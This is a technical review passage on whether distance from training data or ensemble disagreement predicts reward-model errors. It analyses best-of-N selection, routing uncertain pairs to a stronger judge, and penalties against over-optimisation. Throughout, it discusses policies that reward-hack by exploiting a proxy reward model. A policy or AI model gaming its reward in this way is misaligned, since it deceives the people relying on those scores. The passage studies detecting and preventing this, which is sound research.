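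Miao and colleagues also often trained a policy against an ordinary reward model but measured the distance of its responses in the compressed layer of their own reward model. The results therefore show that distance in that layer can identify certain bad responses, including ones that another reward model rewarded, but not that distance finds the mistakes of the model whose embedding it uses.

### The starting policy as the reference

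Miao and colleagues justify their choice of reference set by linking Mahalanobis distance to the leverage bound. They assume that the reward is linear in the compressed layer, that both responses in each training pair come independently from the starting policy, and that the average embedding h is zero. The expected matrix for the difference between two responses is then

E[(h⁺ − h⁻)(h⁺ − h⁻)'] = 2E[hh'].

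Under these assumptions, the starting policy's responses cover the same directions as the training comparisons, so distance from one measures distance from the other. But in the main experiments, the compared responses came from another model, which breaks the assumption about where the pairs come from. The two responses in a pair also share a prompt, so they aren't independent, and the starting policy's responses can vary a lot in directions that the labels contain little information about.

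The conclusion could depend on which data distance is measured from. *Pessimism's Paradox* measured distance from the preference data and found more reward hacking in the policies whose responses were closer to that data.

The measured distance also depends on the embedding. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) compared groups of eight over-optimised and eight normal responses in the policy's hidden states (its internal activations) and found clear differences between them. But the hidden states for the same prompt and response also changed considerably during training, so distances from a reference set embedded at the start would become misleading. A fixed reward model's embedding avoids this problem.

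Miao and colleagues then penalised distance during reinforcement learning by subtracting a multiple of it from the reward. They compared the resulting policies with policies trained on their reward model without the penalty. On Anthropic's harmlessness prompts, the penalised policies won 35% to 44% of the comparisons judged by GPT-4 and lost 16% to 20%, depending on the language model. On the helpfulness prompts, they won 26% to 32% and lost 19% to 28%.

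The smaller gain on helpfulness prompts makes sense, because Miao and colleagues saw no clear reward hacking there even without the penalty. For Llama 2, the distance penalty also beat a KL penalty by 57% to 13% on helpfulness prompts and by 30% to 24% on harmlessness prompts. Penalizing distance in the compressed layer therefore seems to restrict useful changes less than penalizing KL divergence does.

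### Penalising unfamiliar answers in best-of-N

Yu and colleagues tested their prediction-error penalty on tasks where they could check the answers. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 wrote up to 512 answers per problem, and the OpenAssistant reward model scored them. The predictor learned only from the policy's ordinary answers to GSM8K training problems.

The table shows the accuracy of the chosen answers at N = 512. MATH-500 is a set of harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Yu and colleagues did not retrain the predictor for either.

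| Rule for choosing | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Lowest prediction error | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Highest reward after the penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

With the reward alone, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and then fell as N increased. The penalty raised the peak by 3.3 points and accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 points. It helped more when selection was stronger, as you would expect if strong selection favoured unfamiliar answers that the reward model overvalued.

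Yu and colleagues' mathematical model doesn't explain the fall itself. It assumes linear rewards and Gaussian responses, and under those assumptions the true reward of the best-of-N choice keeps rising with N, though more slowly than it would with a perfect reward model. If the false part of the learned reward varies as much as the true part, best-of-N at every N achieves 71% of the gain that a perfect reward model would give. The real reward model's errors must have been concentrated among its highest-scoring answers in some way that the mathematical model leaves out.

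When the predictor's target was a random network instead of the reward model's activations, accuracy at N = 512 was 74.9%. The original method reached 81.0% at the same penalty strength, and the reward alone reached 71.2%. The random version never beat the reward model's peak accuracy, so a general measure of unusual text is apparently not enough.

Predicting the activations more accurately did not help either. A full-size predictor had a training loss of 0.127 and led to 80.2% accuracy at N = 512, while a lighter one had a loss of 0.242 and led to 82.2%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the full-size predictor may have become too good at predicting unfamiliar answers as well as familiar ones. But the difference is only 2 points, and final accuracy is an indirect test of how well a predictor detects novelty.

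### Unfamiliar, overvalued or just bad?

The middle row of the table casts doubt on the claim that the penalty detects reward-model error. It shows the results of choosing the answer with the lowest prediction error, which ignores the reward, so there is no reward error to correct. This rule still achieves 8.8 of the 9.6 points gained on GSM8K. On the other two tasks it does better than combining the penalty with the reward, and on BigBench-Hard it is twice as accurate. Familiar answers were apparently more likely to be correct, regardless of their reward.

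A score that detects bad answers will also seem to predict reward error. Let a be the distance score, r̂ the proxy reward and r* the true reward. Then

Cov(a, r̂ − r*) = Cov(a, r̂) − Cov(a, r*).

If distance is unrelated to the proxy reward but tends to be high for bad answers, the right-hand side is positive. Suppose the proxy and true rewards each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, while distance has a correlation of −0.3 with the true reward and none with the proxy. Distance then has a correlation of 0.3 with the error, even though it contains no information about where this particular reward model is unreliable. The same reasoning applies to the responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked.

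Formatting is probably one reason familiar answers did better. The GSM8K prompt asked for the final number after a special marker, and the predictor trained on the policy's ordinary answers, many of which would have included it. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the marker first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. In another, the penalty moved a short, correct answer with the marker from 976th to first.

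Yu and colleagues say the penalty favours correctly formatted answers. They also note that on easier problems, most responses contain the right answer but some don't follow the required format, and that the penalty alone at least filters those out. If the grader rejected the misformatted answers, removing them would raise accuracy without improving the reasoning.

The results on BigBench-Hard support the same conclusion. Many of its tasks are multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score far more than 1.7%. The reward model was probably choosing responses that the grader couldn't accept, perhaps because they lacked a final answer in the expected form. A predictor trained on school mathematics could recognise a properly finished answer even if it had learned nothing about the new subjects.

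Why the penalty works may matter even to a developer who only wants better answers. A check for the marker would take less compute and be more reliable, and avoiding badly formatted answers doesn't help with a well-formatted answer whose reasoning is wrong. To help separate the explanations, one could discard every answer without the marker, choose the one with the highest reward among the rest, and measure how much of the 9.6-point gain remains for the novelty penalty to explain.

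## Are the most distant comparisons the ones that get mis-ranked?

Reward models mis-rank distant pairs more often than close ones, but the relationship is fairly weak. The most direct evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who assigned every preference pair in two benchmarks a distance-based uncertainty score and sent the most uncertain pairs to a stronger judge. This score predicted errors better than each pair's broad category would have on one benchmark, but worse on the other.

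### The reward model and the two benchmarks

Xu and colleagues built their reward model on Llama-3.1-8B and trained it on 6,766 human comparisons from the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset. With a Gaussian-process output that measures uncertainty, the model was only slightly less accurate than a version without it, ranking 79.3% of 352 held-out pairs correctly compared with 80.1%.

*RewardBench*, the easier benchmark, has 2,985 pairs in four categories. The chat pairs mostly compare a strong language model's answer with a weak one's. The chat-hard pairs include trick questions, where the worse response looks good but answers a slightly different prompt. The safety pairs test whether a reward model prefers a refusal when answering would be dangerous, and an answer when the prompt only sounds dangerous. The reasoning pairs compare correct mathematics and code with versions that contain mistakes.

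Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, designed a harder test to separate substance from style. For each of 1,327 prompts, they produced a good and a bad response, usually with the same language model, GPT-4o. They then made three versions of each response: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every good version with every bad one gives nine pairs per prompt, or 11,943 in total:

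- in the three "normal" pairs, both responses have the same style;
- in the three "easy" pairs, the good response has the more elaborate style;
- in the three "hard" pairs, the bad response has the more elaborate style.

One example shows why the hard pairs are hard. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to a copy with one wrong word, and 4.66 to a longer version with the same mistake.

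For each category, the table shows the accuracy of Xu and colleagues' reward model and of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model they used as the stronger judge.

| Category | Pairs | Reward model | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: chat | 358 | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| RewardBench: chat hard | 456 | 73.8% | 85.8% |
| RewardBench: safety | 740 | 89.4% | 91.1% |
| RewardBench: reasoning | 1,431 | 90.0% | 96.9% |
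| RM-Bench: chat | 1,161 | 67.1% | 76.8% |
| RM-Bench: safety | 3,969 | 91.2% | 92.0% |
| RM-Bench: mathematics | 4,761 | 59.5% | 95.7% |
| RM-Bench: code | 2,052 | 54.2% | 87.8% |

The reward model's overall accuracy was 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench. Overall accuracy is the unweighted average of the accuracies in a benchmark's four categories.

Average uncertainty was higher on both benchmarks than on HelpSteer2, so the score reflected the change of dataset. But compared with the held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, accuracy was 8 points higher on RewardBench and 11 points lower on RM-Bench. Average uncertainty would therefore have been a poor guide to which dataset the model would do worst on. One likely reason for the higher accuracy on RewardBench is that its pairs usually have a clear right answer, while ordinary human preferences are noisy.

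### How strong is the correlation?

When Xu and colleagues sorted the pairs by uncertainty, accuracy tended to fall as uncertainty rose. Their paper gives p-values below 10⁻²⁹ for RewardBench and 10⁻¹³⁶ for RM-Bench. These values rule out chance, but they don't mean the relationship is strong. With 2,985 pairs, a correlation of only 0.04 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The RM-Bench p-value is also smaller than it should be, because the nine pairs for each prompt aren't independent.

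The size of the correlation appears on the conference poster, where Xu and colleagues report −0.21 for RewardBench and −0.23 for RM-Bench. These values look smaller than they are, because a ranking is either right or wrong, and a correlation with a yes-or-no outcome can't reach 1. If p is the share of pairs that the model mis-ranks and no two pairs have the same uncertainty, then

size of the rank correlation = (AUROC − 0.5) × √(12p(1 − p)).

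The reward model mis-ranked about 12% of all pairs in RewardBench and 30% in RM-Bench. At these error rates, even a perfect error detector would have a correlation of only 0.56 on RewardBench and 0.79 on RM-Bench. The reported correlations correspond to AUROCs of about 0.69 and 0.64, respectively.

Both are clearly better than chance, and good enough to save some reviewing effort. But many errors have low uncertainty, and many highly uncertain rankings are correct.

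### Sending the most uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues tried four uncertainty thresholds on each benchmark. Each threshold determined how many pairs went to DeepSeek-R1, and they compared each with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

Sending every RewardBench pair to the judge, DeepSeek-R1, raises accuracy from 87.3% to 92.3%, a gain of 5.0 points. Sending only the most uncertain 9.2% of pairs raises it to 89.2%, a gain of 1.9 points, or 38% of the full gain.

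| Benchmark | Pairs sent | Accuracy, most uncertain sent | Gain recovered, most uncertain | Gain recovered, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 1.9% | 88.0% | 14% | −2% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 38% | 4% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 66% | 18% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 86% | 36% |
| RM-Bench | 2.0% | 68.7% | 3% | 2% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 18% | 10% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 43% | 27% |
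| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 69% | 45% |

On average, random routing should recover a share of the gain equal to the share of pairs it sends. On RewardBench it recovered less than that, presumably by chance, which makes the uncertainty score look a little too good. The score's advantage is still large against the expected values, with 38% of the gain recovered compared with 9% for random routing, and 86% compared with 43%.

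These results also show where the gain comes from. The next table divides the pairs into bands, from most to least uncertain, and shows the gain per pair sent, where 1 is the average for the whole benchmark.

| Band | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain 2% | 7.2 | 1.7 |
| From 2% to about 10% | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| From about 10% to about 25% | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| From about 25% to about 43% | 1.1 | 1.5 |
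| The rest | 0.2 | 0.6 |

On RewardBench, the gain falls steadily as pairs get closer to the training data, although the most distant band contains only 58 pairs. On RM-Bench, the score separates the most uncertain 44% of pairs from the rest, but differences in uncertainty within that 44% hardly matter. A developer who could check only the most uncertain 2% of pairs would gain little more per pair than one who checked the most uncertain 44%.

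### Finding errors and fixing them

The recovered gain is an imperfect measure of error detection because it also depends on the judge. The gain from sending a group of pairs to the judge is the number of errors it fixes minus the number of correct rankings it reverses. Suppose the reward model mis-ranks 40 of 100 pairs, and the judge fixes 30 of these but reverses 5 of the other 60. The gain is 25 pairs. A perfect judge would achieve the same gain on a group with only 25 errors.

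On RM-Bench, the reward model mis-ranked 40.5% of mathematics pairs, and the judge, DeepSeek-R1, gained 36.2 points, equal to 89% of the error rate. In chat, the error rate was 32.9%, but the judge gained only 9.7 points, equal to 29% of it. An error in mathematics therefore counts about three times as much in the routing test as an error in chat, so a score that was excellent at finding chat errors would look mediocre.

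It also means the flat bands on RM-Bench have two possible explanations. The most uncertain pairs may contain no more errors than moderately uncertain ones, or they may contain additional errors that DeepSeek-R1 can't fix. The routing results alone don't show which explanation is right.

Newer judges would change the numbers but not remove the problem. In *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*, Lail (2026) got a GPT-5.4 judge to 83.6% accuracy by giving it criteria for each task and combining several of its scores, but it still failed on about one item in six.

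### Errors or categories?

A score can also predict errors just by recognising difficult subjects, which wouldn't help an expert choose among pairs on the same subject.

One way to see how much of the result this could explain is to score each pair using only the reward model's error rate in that pair's category. The first table has all the numbers needed to calculate the AUROC of these scores.

| Predictor of mis-ranking | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
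|---|---|---|
| Distance-based uncertainty | about 0.69 | about 0.64 |
| Error rate of the pair's category | about 0.63 | about 0.69 |

On RM-Bench, ranking pairs by their category's error rate would predict errors better than the uncertainty did. This method has an unfair advantage because it requires knowing the error rates in advance. But it can't distinguish between pairs in the same category, and distinguishing them is the main purpose of a score for individual pairs.

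The routing results on RM-Bench are consistent with this. Mathematics and code make up 6,813 of the 11,943 pairs and account for 87% of the judge's gain in overall accuracy. If a developer sent the judge only mathematics and code pairs, chosen at random, the largest budget of 5,270 calls would cover 77% of them and recover about 67% of the judge's gain, compared with 69% for the uncertainty score. With 1,285 calls, random selection would recover 16% and the uncertainty score 18%. A simple subject classifier would therefore have done almost as well as the uncertainty score. This doesn't prove that the score worked by recognising mathematics and code, because Xu and colleagues don't report how many calls went to each category.

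RewardBench provides better evidence of error detection within categories. With 274 calls, the reward model's accuracy on reasoning pairs rose from 90.0% to 93.7%, which is 54% of the judge's gain there. Those calls could have covered at most 19% of the reasoning pairs. However, RewardBench gives mathematics and code equal weight within this category, although it has only 447 mathematics pairs and 984 code pairs. A score that sent most calls to mathematics pairs could therefore recover much of the gain without distinguishing good rankings from bad ones among those pairs.

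The chat results are harder to explain in this way. At the largest budget, accuracy on chat pairs was 98.3%, compared with 95.8% for the reward model alone and 95.5% for the judge alone. Accuracy could exceed both only if the judge did better on the pairs it was sent and the reward model did better on the rest. But the improvement over the reward model is only about nine pairs.

In safety, uncertainty routing was less accurate than random routing at the two larger budgets. At the largest, accuracy was 90.0% with uncertainty routing and 91.6% with random routing. Perhaps uncertainty routing sent few safety pairs because they looked familiar, or perhaps the random draw was lucky.

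Calculating AUROC separately within each category of Xu and colleagues' data would show how much the categories matter. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for language models that look for reward hacking, reports both a pooled AUROC for all its data and an average over the separate sources, because a detector can get a high pooled AUROC by separating easy positive cases in one source from easy negative cases in another. If the AUROC within mathematics were near 0.5 in Xu and colleagues' data, it would mean that the score only distinguishes mathematics from other subjects.

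### Pairs with misleading style

RM-Bench also shows how well the score works for one specific cause of error. The reward model was right on 87.2% of easy pairs, 72.0% of normal pairs and 44.9% of hard pairs, where the bad response has the more elaborate style. Hard pairs therefore accounted for more than half of its errors.

| RM-Bench pairs | Judge's full gain | Recovered with 10.7% of calls | Recovered with 44.1% of calls |
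|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6.8 points | 28% | 94% |
| Normal | 19.3 points | 22% | 77% |
| Hard | 34.0 points | 13% | 60% |

The score helped least on the hard pairs, where there was most to gain. At the smaller budget, it recovered 13% of the possible gain on those pairs, barely more than the 11% expected from random choice. The difference between hard pairs and the others can't come from the prompts' subjects, because every prompt contributes three pairs of each type.

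This is probably because a well-formatted, detailed answer doesn't look unusual to a reward model even when it is wrong, so style can mislead the model on a pair it treats as familiar. DeepSeek-R1 was also less accurate on hard pairs (78.9%) than on normal ones (91.3%), but the recovered share already accounts for its overall accuracy on each type.

### The baseline that is missing

Xu and colleagues compared their score only with random choice. The obvious alternative is the reward margin, the difference between the predicted rewards for the two responses, which every reward model provides without a distance calculation. If the predicted probabilities are at all accurate, the model will make more mistakes on pairs where it gives each response close to a 50% chance of being preferred.

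The margin could easily perform as well as the score. Suppose that in half of the pairs, a well-calibrated model gives one response a 95% chance of being preferred, and in the other half it gives one response a 70% chance. It then mis-ranks 5% of the first half and 30% of the second. Sorting the pairs by margin gives an AUROC of 0.72, which is higher than Xu and colleagues' score achieved on either benchmark.

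They do have a reason to prefer distance, which is supposed to track epistemic uncertainty, the kind a better-informed judge might resolve. A small margin can also come from real disagreement, which no judge can resolve. This is a sensible reason to compare the two measures, but it doesn't replace the comparison. The benchmarks they used also have verified answers, so real disagreement between judges should matter less there than in ordinary preference data.

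They did show that, at similar margins, pairs from the benchmarks had higher uncertainty on average than pairs from HelpSteer2. So the score contains information about which dataset a pair comes from that the margin doesn't, but it remains unclear how much the score adds about errors.

Comparing methods at equal numbers of calls also slightly overstates the score's advantage, because DeepSeek-R1 took longer on the uncertain pairs. On RewardBench, sending it the most uncertain 24% of pairs took 540 seconds and gave 90.6% accuracy. Random routing could send 42.5% of the pairs in the same time and reached 89.1%. The score's lead was therefore 1.5 points for equal time, compared with 2.4 points for equal calls. Xu and colleagues interpret the longer times as a sign that uncertain pairs are harder. That may be true, but the times would also be longer if the score mostly selected mathematics and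 code questions, which usually require more reasoning.

### Routing while a policy is trained

Xu and colleagues also tested routing during reinforcement learning. They trained a policy on 19,456 prompts, generated four responses to each, and let DeepSeek-R1 compare the most uncertain pairs.

The results slightly favour uncertainty-based routing. The table shows how often the trained policy beat a reference model on two tests of general helpfulness.

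| Routing | Pairs sent | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28.1% | 25.4% |
| Most uncertain | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% |
| Random | 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% |

The confidence intervals on Arena-Hard extend about 2 points either way, more than the difference between the two kinds of routing. In another run, sending a random 6.4% of pairs to the judge gave 26.5% on Arena-Hard, lower than using no judge. Using a better judge on a few pairs is unlikely to have harmed the policy, so the differences between runs are probably mostly noise. Xu and colleagues also didn't measure how many of the policy's responses the reward model mis-ranked, so their results don't show whether distance finds errors better or worse once the policy has started to exploit them.

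### Other tests on individual outputs

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, tested whether uncertainty identifies inaccurate scores, not whether it identifies wrong rankings. Their reward model predicts a range for each response's rating, and a wider range means higher uncertainty. They used held-out data to adjust the ranges so that about 90% contain the true rating, a technique called conformal prediction. They then measured the error on the half of the test responses with the narrowest ranges.

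The table compares this with an ensemble and with choosing half the responses at random, using ratings from UltraFeedback. R² is the share of the variation in true ratings that the predictions explain.

| Method | Mean squared error on the kept half | R² on the kept half |
|---|---|---|
| Random half | 1.481 | 0.563 |
| Ensemble | 0.473 | 0.632 |
| Pan and colleagues' ranges | 0.383 | 0.794 |

The ensemble's half had 68% less error than a random half, but its R² was only slightly higher. The error was lower mostly because the ensemble selected responses whose true ratings were close together. Dividing the error by 1 − R² gives the variance of the true ratings, which was 3.4 in the random half and 1.3 in the ensemble's half. Responses with similar ratings are easy to score accurately, because even a model that gave all of them the average rating would have a small error.

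Pan and colleagues' own method explains much more of the variation. Some of that advantage could come from better predictions overall rather than better selection, because each method trains its own model and Pan and colleagues report errors only for the kept half. The test responses also come from the same datasets as the training data, so the experiment tests whether a model can identify its less accurate predictions on familiar data. They warn that a severe distribution shift could make the ranges unreliable, and they did not test a distance score.

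*RewardUQ* tests a form of leverage, the uncertainty of its Bayesian linear head. It divides RewardBench pairs into four groups, according to whether the ranking is right and whether the model is confident. One simple measure is the share of correct rankings that are confident minus the share of wrong rankings that are confident. If a model is confident about 40% of its correct rankings and 20% of its wrong ones, the measure is 0.2. If its confidence is unrelated to error, the measure is about zero.

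This measure is close to what an expert reviewer would want to know, although the main results use a version that also rewards accuracy. In either version, a ranking can be confident because uncertainty is low or the margin is large, so the measure can't show how much distance alone contributes.

*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) uses a more direct test, on reward models that write out a verdict on each step of an answer. It uses AUROC to measure how well uncertainty predicts whether each verdict is correct. It also removes the most uncertain verdicts and measures how good the remaining ones are. Both methods would also work with distance in place of uncertainty and with ordinary reward models, and neither depends on the skill of a second judge.

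None of these studies sent the uncertain outputs to human experts. Xu and colleagues suggest doing so in future work and adding the new labels to the training data. Experts might correct some errors that DeepSeek-R1 can't, but their labels would be noisier than the verified answers in the benchmarks. According to *RewardBench*, disagreement between annotators limits accuracy on some older human preference datasets to 60–70%.

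## Which predicts error better, distance or disagreement?

Weak evidence slightly favors distance over disagreement as a predictor of error. Zhang and colleagues found that during reinforcement learning, distance tracked the gap between proxy and gold reward at least as well as disagreement did. In *RewardUQ*, a distance-based method usually had the best score on preference pairs, but that score also rewards accuracy. *Pessimism's Paradox* favors disagreement, which rose with reward hacking while distance fell.

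### Tracking the gap during reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues used the proxy-gold design on two datasets: Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with summaries. They labelled the preference pairs with 13-billion-parameter gold reward models, reversed 30% of the labels at random, and trained a 7-billion-parameter proxy on the result. They then optimised a policy of the same size as the proxy against it for 1,500 steps, with no KL penalty, to make over-optimisation as severe as possible.

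Every ten steps, they recorded the policy's responses and calculated the gold reward, the proxy reward and three measures of uncertainty. The first measure was the leverage score from their error bound, calculated in the proxy's embedding. The second was the disagreement among three 7-billion-parameter reward models. The third was the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models, which together are about as large as the single proxy.

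The table shows the Pearson correlation between each measure and the proxy-gold gap. The correlation is 1 if the data points lie exactly on a rising straight line and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one.

| Measure | Anthropic dialogues | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage, one 7B model | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Disagreement, three 7B models | 0.980 | 0.909 |
| Disagreement, three 3B models | 0.787 | −0.594 |

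The small ensemble failed on TL;DR, where its members tended to agree more as the gap grew. Five 3B models did not fix the problem, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the size of the reward models matters more than their number.

But the test was harder for the small ensemble than for the leverage score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that smaller models learn preferences less well. The policy was also exploiting the 7B proxy, so the 3B models' disagreement had to predict the errors of a model outside their ensemble, while the leverage score came from the proxy itself. The 7B ensemble is a fairer comparison, and it did as well as leverage on the dialogues and somewhat worse on TL;DR.

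Zhang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a 3B policy and a 3B proxy. The leverage score still rose with the gap, so the score doesn't need a 7B model to work. But they give no correlations for this run and don't describe how the 3B ensemble compared.

### Why the correlations are so high

Zhang and colleagues' correlation of 0.98 looks far stronger than the 0.36 that Gleave and Irving found between disagreement and error on individual comparisons. The main reason for the gap is probably that the two correlations measure different things. The 0.98 almost certainly comes from averages over many responses at each stage of training.

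Averaging can turn a weak relationship into a strong one. Suppose average distance and average error rise together during training, each with a variance of 1 across stages. Within each stage, the distances and errors of individual responses each have a variance of 9 and are unrelated to each other. The correlation across all individual responses is then 0.1. Averaging 64 responses at each stage, the batch size in this experiment, raises it to 0.88, but distance still wouldn't help you choose between two responses from the same stage.

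Leverage, disagreement and the gap all rise during training, which also inflates the correlations. If the gap grew with the square of the number of training steps, the step number alone would have a correlation of 0.97 with it, and a measure that grew with the square root of the step number would have a correlation of 0.90. Leverage may therefore have a higher correlation than disagreement on TL;DR (0.994 versus 0.909) only because it rose late in training, as the gap did, while disagreement rose earlier.

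Timing matters to a developer deciding when to stop training, and there is some evidence that leverage and error are related by more than a shared trend. Between steps 100 and 500 on TL;DR, the proxy and gold rewards stayed close together and the leverage score didn't rise much, while a Gaussian-process measure of distance, calculated from 2,000 randomly chosen training examples, rose considerably. On the dialogues, the two distance measures behaved alike.

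The choice of distance measure can matter as much as the choice between distance and disagreement. Zhang and colleagues preferred leverage partly because it fitted the gap better on TL;DR, so its 0.994 on that dataset is a little inflated. A fair test would need a dataset they hadn't used to choose the measure.

### Penalising each signal

If one signal predicts error better, subtracting it from the reward should produce a better policy. Zhang and colleagues tested this with reward models trained on the original human labels. GPT-4 compared the policies' responses in both orders, and three people voted whenever its two results conflicted or it rated the responses as tied.

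The policy trained with leverage as the penalty won more comparisons than the one penalised for the 3B ensemble's disagreement. It won 39.5% of 200 dialogue comparisons and lost 31.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. On 100 Reddit posts, it won 64% and lost 26%, which is unlikely to be chance. But the two policies probably also optimised different rewards, because the ensemble method normally optimises the average score of its members, which here were the weaker 3B models.

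The study did not directly compare the leverage penalty with a penalty based on the 7B ensemble, but it compared each with AdvPO, a method Zhang and colleagues designed. The table shows AdvPO's lead over each penalty, calculated as its win percentage minus its loss percentage, so a smaller number is better for the penalty.

| AdvPO's opponent | Lead on dialogues | Lead on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage penalty | 11.5 points | 37 points |
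| Disagreement penalty, three 7B models | 7.4 points | 27 points |
| Disagreement penalty, three 3B models | 12.5 points | 57 points |
| Disagreement penalty, five adapters | 46.5 points | 68 points |

On both datasets, the 7B ensemble did slightly better against AdvPO than the leverage penalty did. With so few prompts, the differences could easily be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that leverage is the better signal when each ensemble member is as large as the single reward model.

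AdvPO also uses leverage, but it measures the uncertainty of the whole policy instead of each response. Let g be the embedding of a policy's response minus that of a reference response, such as the one people preferred in the dataset. Penalizing each response separately amounts to averaging √(g'M⁻¹g) over all responses. AdvPO averages g first, giving ḡ, and uses √(ḡ'M⁻¹ḡ).

The leverage of the average g is never larger than the average leverage. Suppose M is 1, and half of the responses have g = 1 while the other half have g = −1. The average leverage is 1, but the average g is 0, so its leverage is 0. Using the leverage of the average makes sense for estimating the policy's average reward, because an error in the head's weight would raise half the scores and lower the rest by the same amount, leaving the average unchanged. AdvPO therefore penalises the policy only for moving in a consistent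 direction that the data cover poorly, and it doesn't help find individual responses with inaccurate scores.

Some of AdvPO's advantage seems to come from its reference responses rather than from leverage. Its smallest lead on TL;DR was 16 points, over ordinary reinforcement learning that used the same reference responses but no uncertainty.

### Right or wrong, confident or not

*RewardUQ* compares the signals on preference pairs instead of stages of training. Its Bayesian linear head represents distance, since its uncertainty is a form of leverage score. Three other methods measure disagreement:

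- **Heads:** 20 small two-layer networks share one frozen embedding.
- **Adapters:** eight adapters each have their own linear head.
- **Dropout:** the method randomly switches off part of the final embedding, repeats this 20 times, and measures how much an implicit reward varies.

The experiments used Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and reward models with up to 8 billion parameters that Skywork built from Qwen 3 using about 26 million preference pairs. The comparison includes adapters and dropout only up to 4 billion parameters because they take more computation. Each method was trained separately on datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, then tested on RewardBench.

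A model ranks a pair confidently when the intervals around its two scores don't overlap. The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs that it ranks confidently and correctly, and the confident-false rate is the share that it ranks confidently but wrongly. Suppose a model ranks 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly, 560 of them confidently, and ranks the other 200 wrongly, 40 of them confidently. Its confident-true rate is 56%, and its confident-false rate is 4%.

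*RewardUQ* combines the two rates, CT and CF, with the overall accuracy W:

score = CT / (W + 0.2(1 − W)) − CF / ((1 − W) + 0.2W).

The model in the example scores 0.67 − 0.11 = 0.56, which is lower than the 0.62 of a model that is 90% accurate and confident about every pair. Yet only the first model's confidence helps to identify its errors.

The separate rates also depend on accuracy, because both are shares of all pairs. If the first model's accuracy rose to 90% while it stayed confident about 70% of correct rankings and 20% of wrong ones, its confident-true rate would rise to 63% and its confident-false rate would fall to 2%. Both rates would improve even though the model's confidence would be no better at distinguishing correct rankings from wrong ones.

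The width of the intervals also affects the result. Suppose that with narrow intervals, 95% of a method's correct rankings and 70% of its wrong ones count as confident. With wider intervals, the figures are 70% and 25%, and with very wide ones they are 30% and 5%. The difference between the two percentages rises from 25 points to 45 and then falls back to 25, even though the method ranks the pairs by certainty in the same order each time. AUROC depends only on that order, so it would be the same in all three cases.

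*RewardUQ* uses different interval widths for different methods. The intervals extend two standard deviations either way for the head ensemble and for dropout, but only half the estimated standard deviation for the Bayesian head. That estimate is too low because it leaves out the weights p(1 − p) in the Bayesian formula. No weight exceeds 0.25, so leaving them out at least halves the standard deviation wherever the data outweigh the prior. There, the Bayesian head's intervals extend at most about a quarter of the standard deviation given by the full formula. Narrow intervals may be sensible here, since requiring the two intervals not to overlap is a very cautious rule, but the comparison then depends on interval width as well as the quality of the two signals.

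### When distance came out ahead

On UltraFeedback, the smallest of the three datasets, the head ensemble did better than the Bayesian head. *RewardUQ* therefore makes no definite recommendation. The researchers also chose every method's settings, such as the learning rate, on UltraFeedback, so the Bayesian head's lead on the other two datasets could be partly because its settings transferred better.

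The starting model mattered more than the method, and it also changed how the methods ranked. The two methods that keep the embedding frozen, the Bayesian head and the head ensemble, worked well when they started from a Skywork reward model. When every method started from an ordinary Qwen 3 model, these two did worse than adapters and dropout, which also train the layers below the head. In that setting, two methods based on disagreement (adapters and dropout) beat the one based on distance (the Bayesian head).

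This is consistent with a limit of the leverage bound, which assumes that the embedding can express the true reward. An embedding from a general language model may not separate good answers from bad ones in a way that a linear head can use. A Skywork embedding already does, because it was trained on millions of comparisons.

But starting from Skywork also changes which data the distance is measured from. The Bayesian head's matrix contains only the pairs used to train the new head, not the 26 million that shaped the embedding. A response can be far from the new head's pairs but close to the embedding's. The distance-based method therefore did best when it measured distance from only a small part of the preference data used to train the reward model.

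Calibration doesn't help to choose between the signals, because the expected calibration error generally stayed below 0.10 and the error of the confidence bounds below 0.04 with every method. One exception was the head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, whose bounds became much less reliable. The ranking score also improved less and less as models got larger, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

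### Closer to the data, but more disagreement

*Pessimism's Paradox* used DPO on UltraFeedback pairs to train three versions of a 14-billion-parameter policy. The versions differed in how cautious the training was, meaning how strongly it held the policy to its starting point. The paper then trained each version with reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward. The reward models had also been trained on UltraFeedback, so the paper could measure how far the policy's answers were from that data.

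| Constraint in DPO | Cosine distance | Disagreement | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | about 0.175 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| Medium | in between | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| Strong | about 0.163 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

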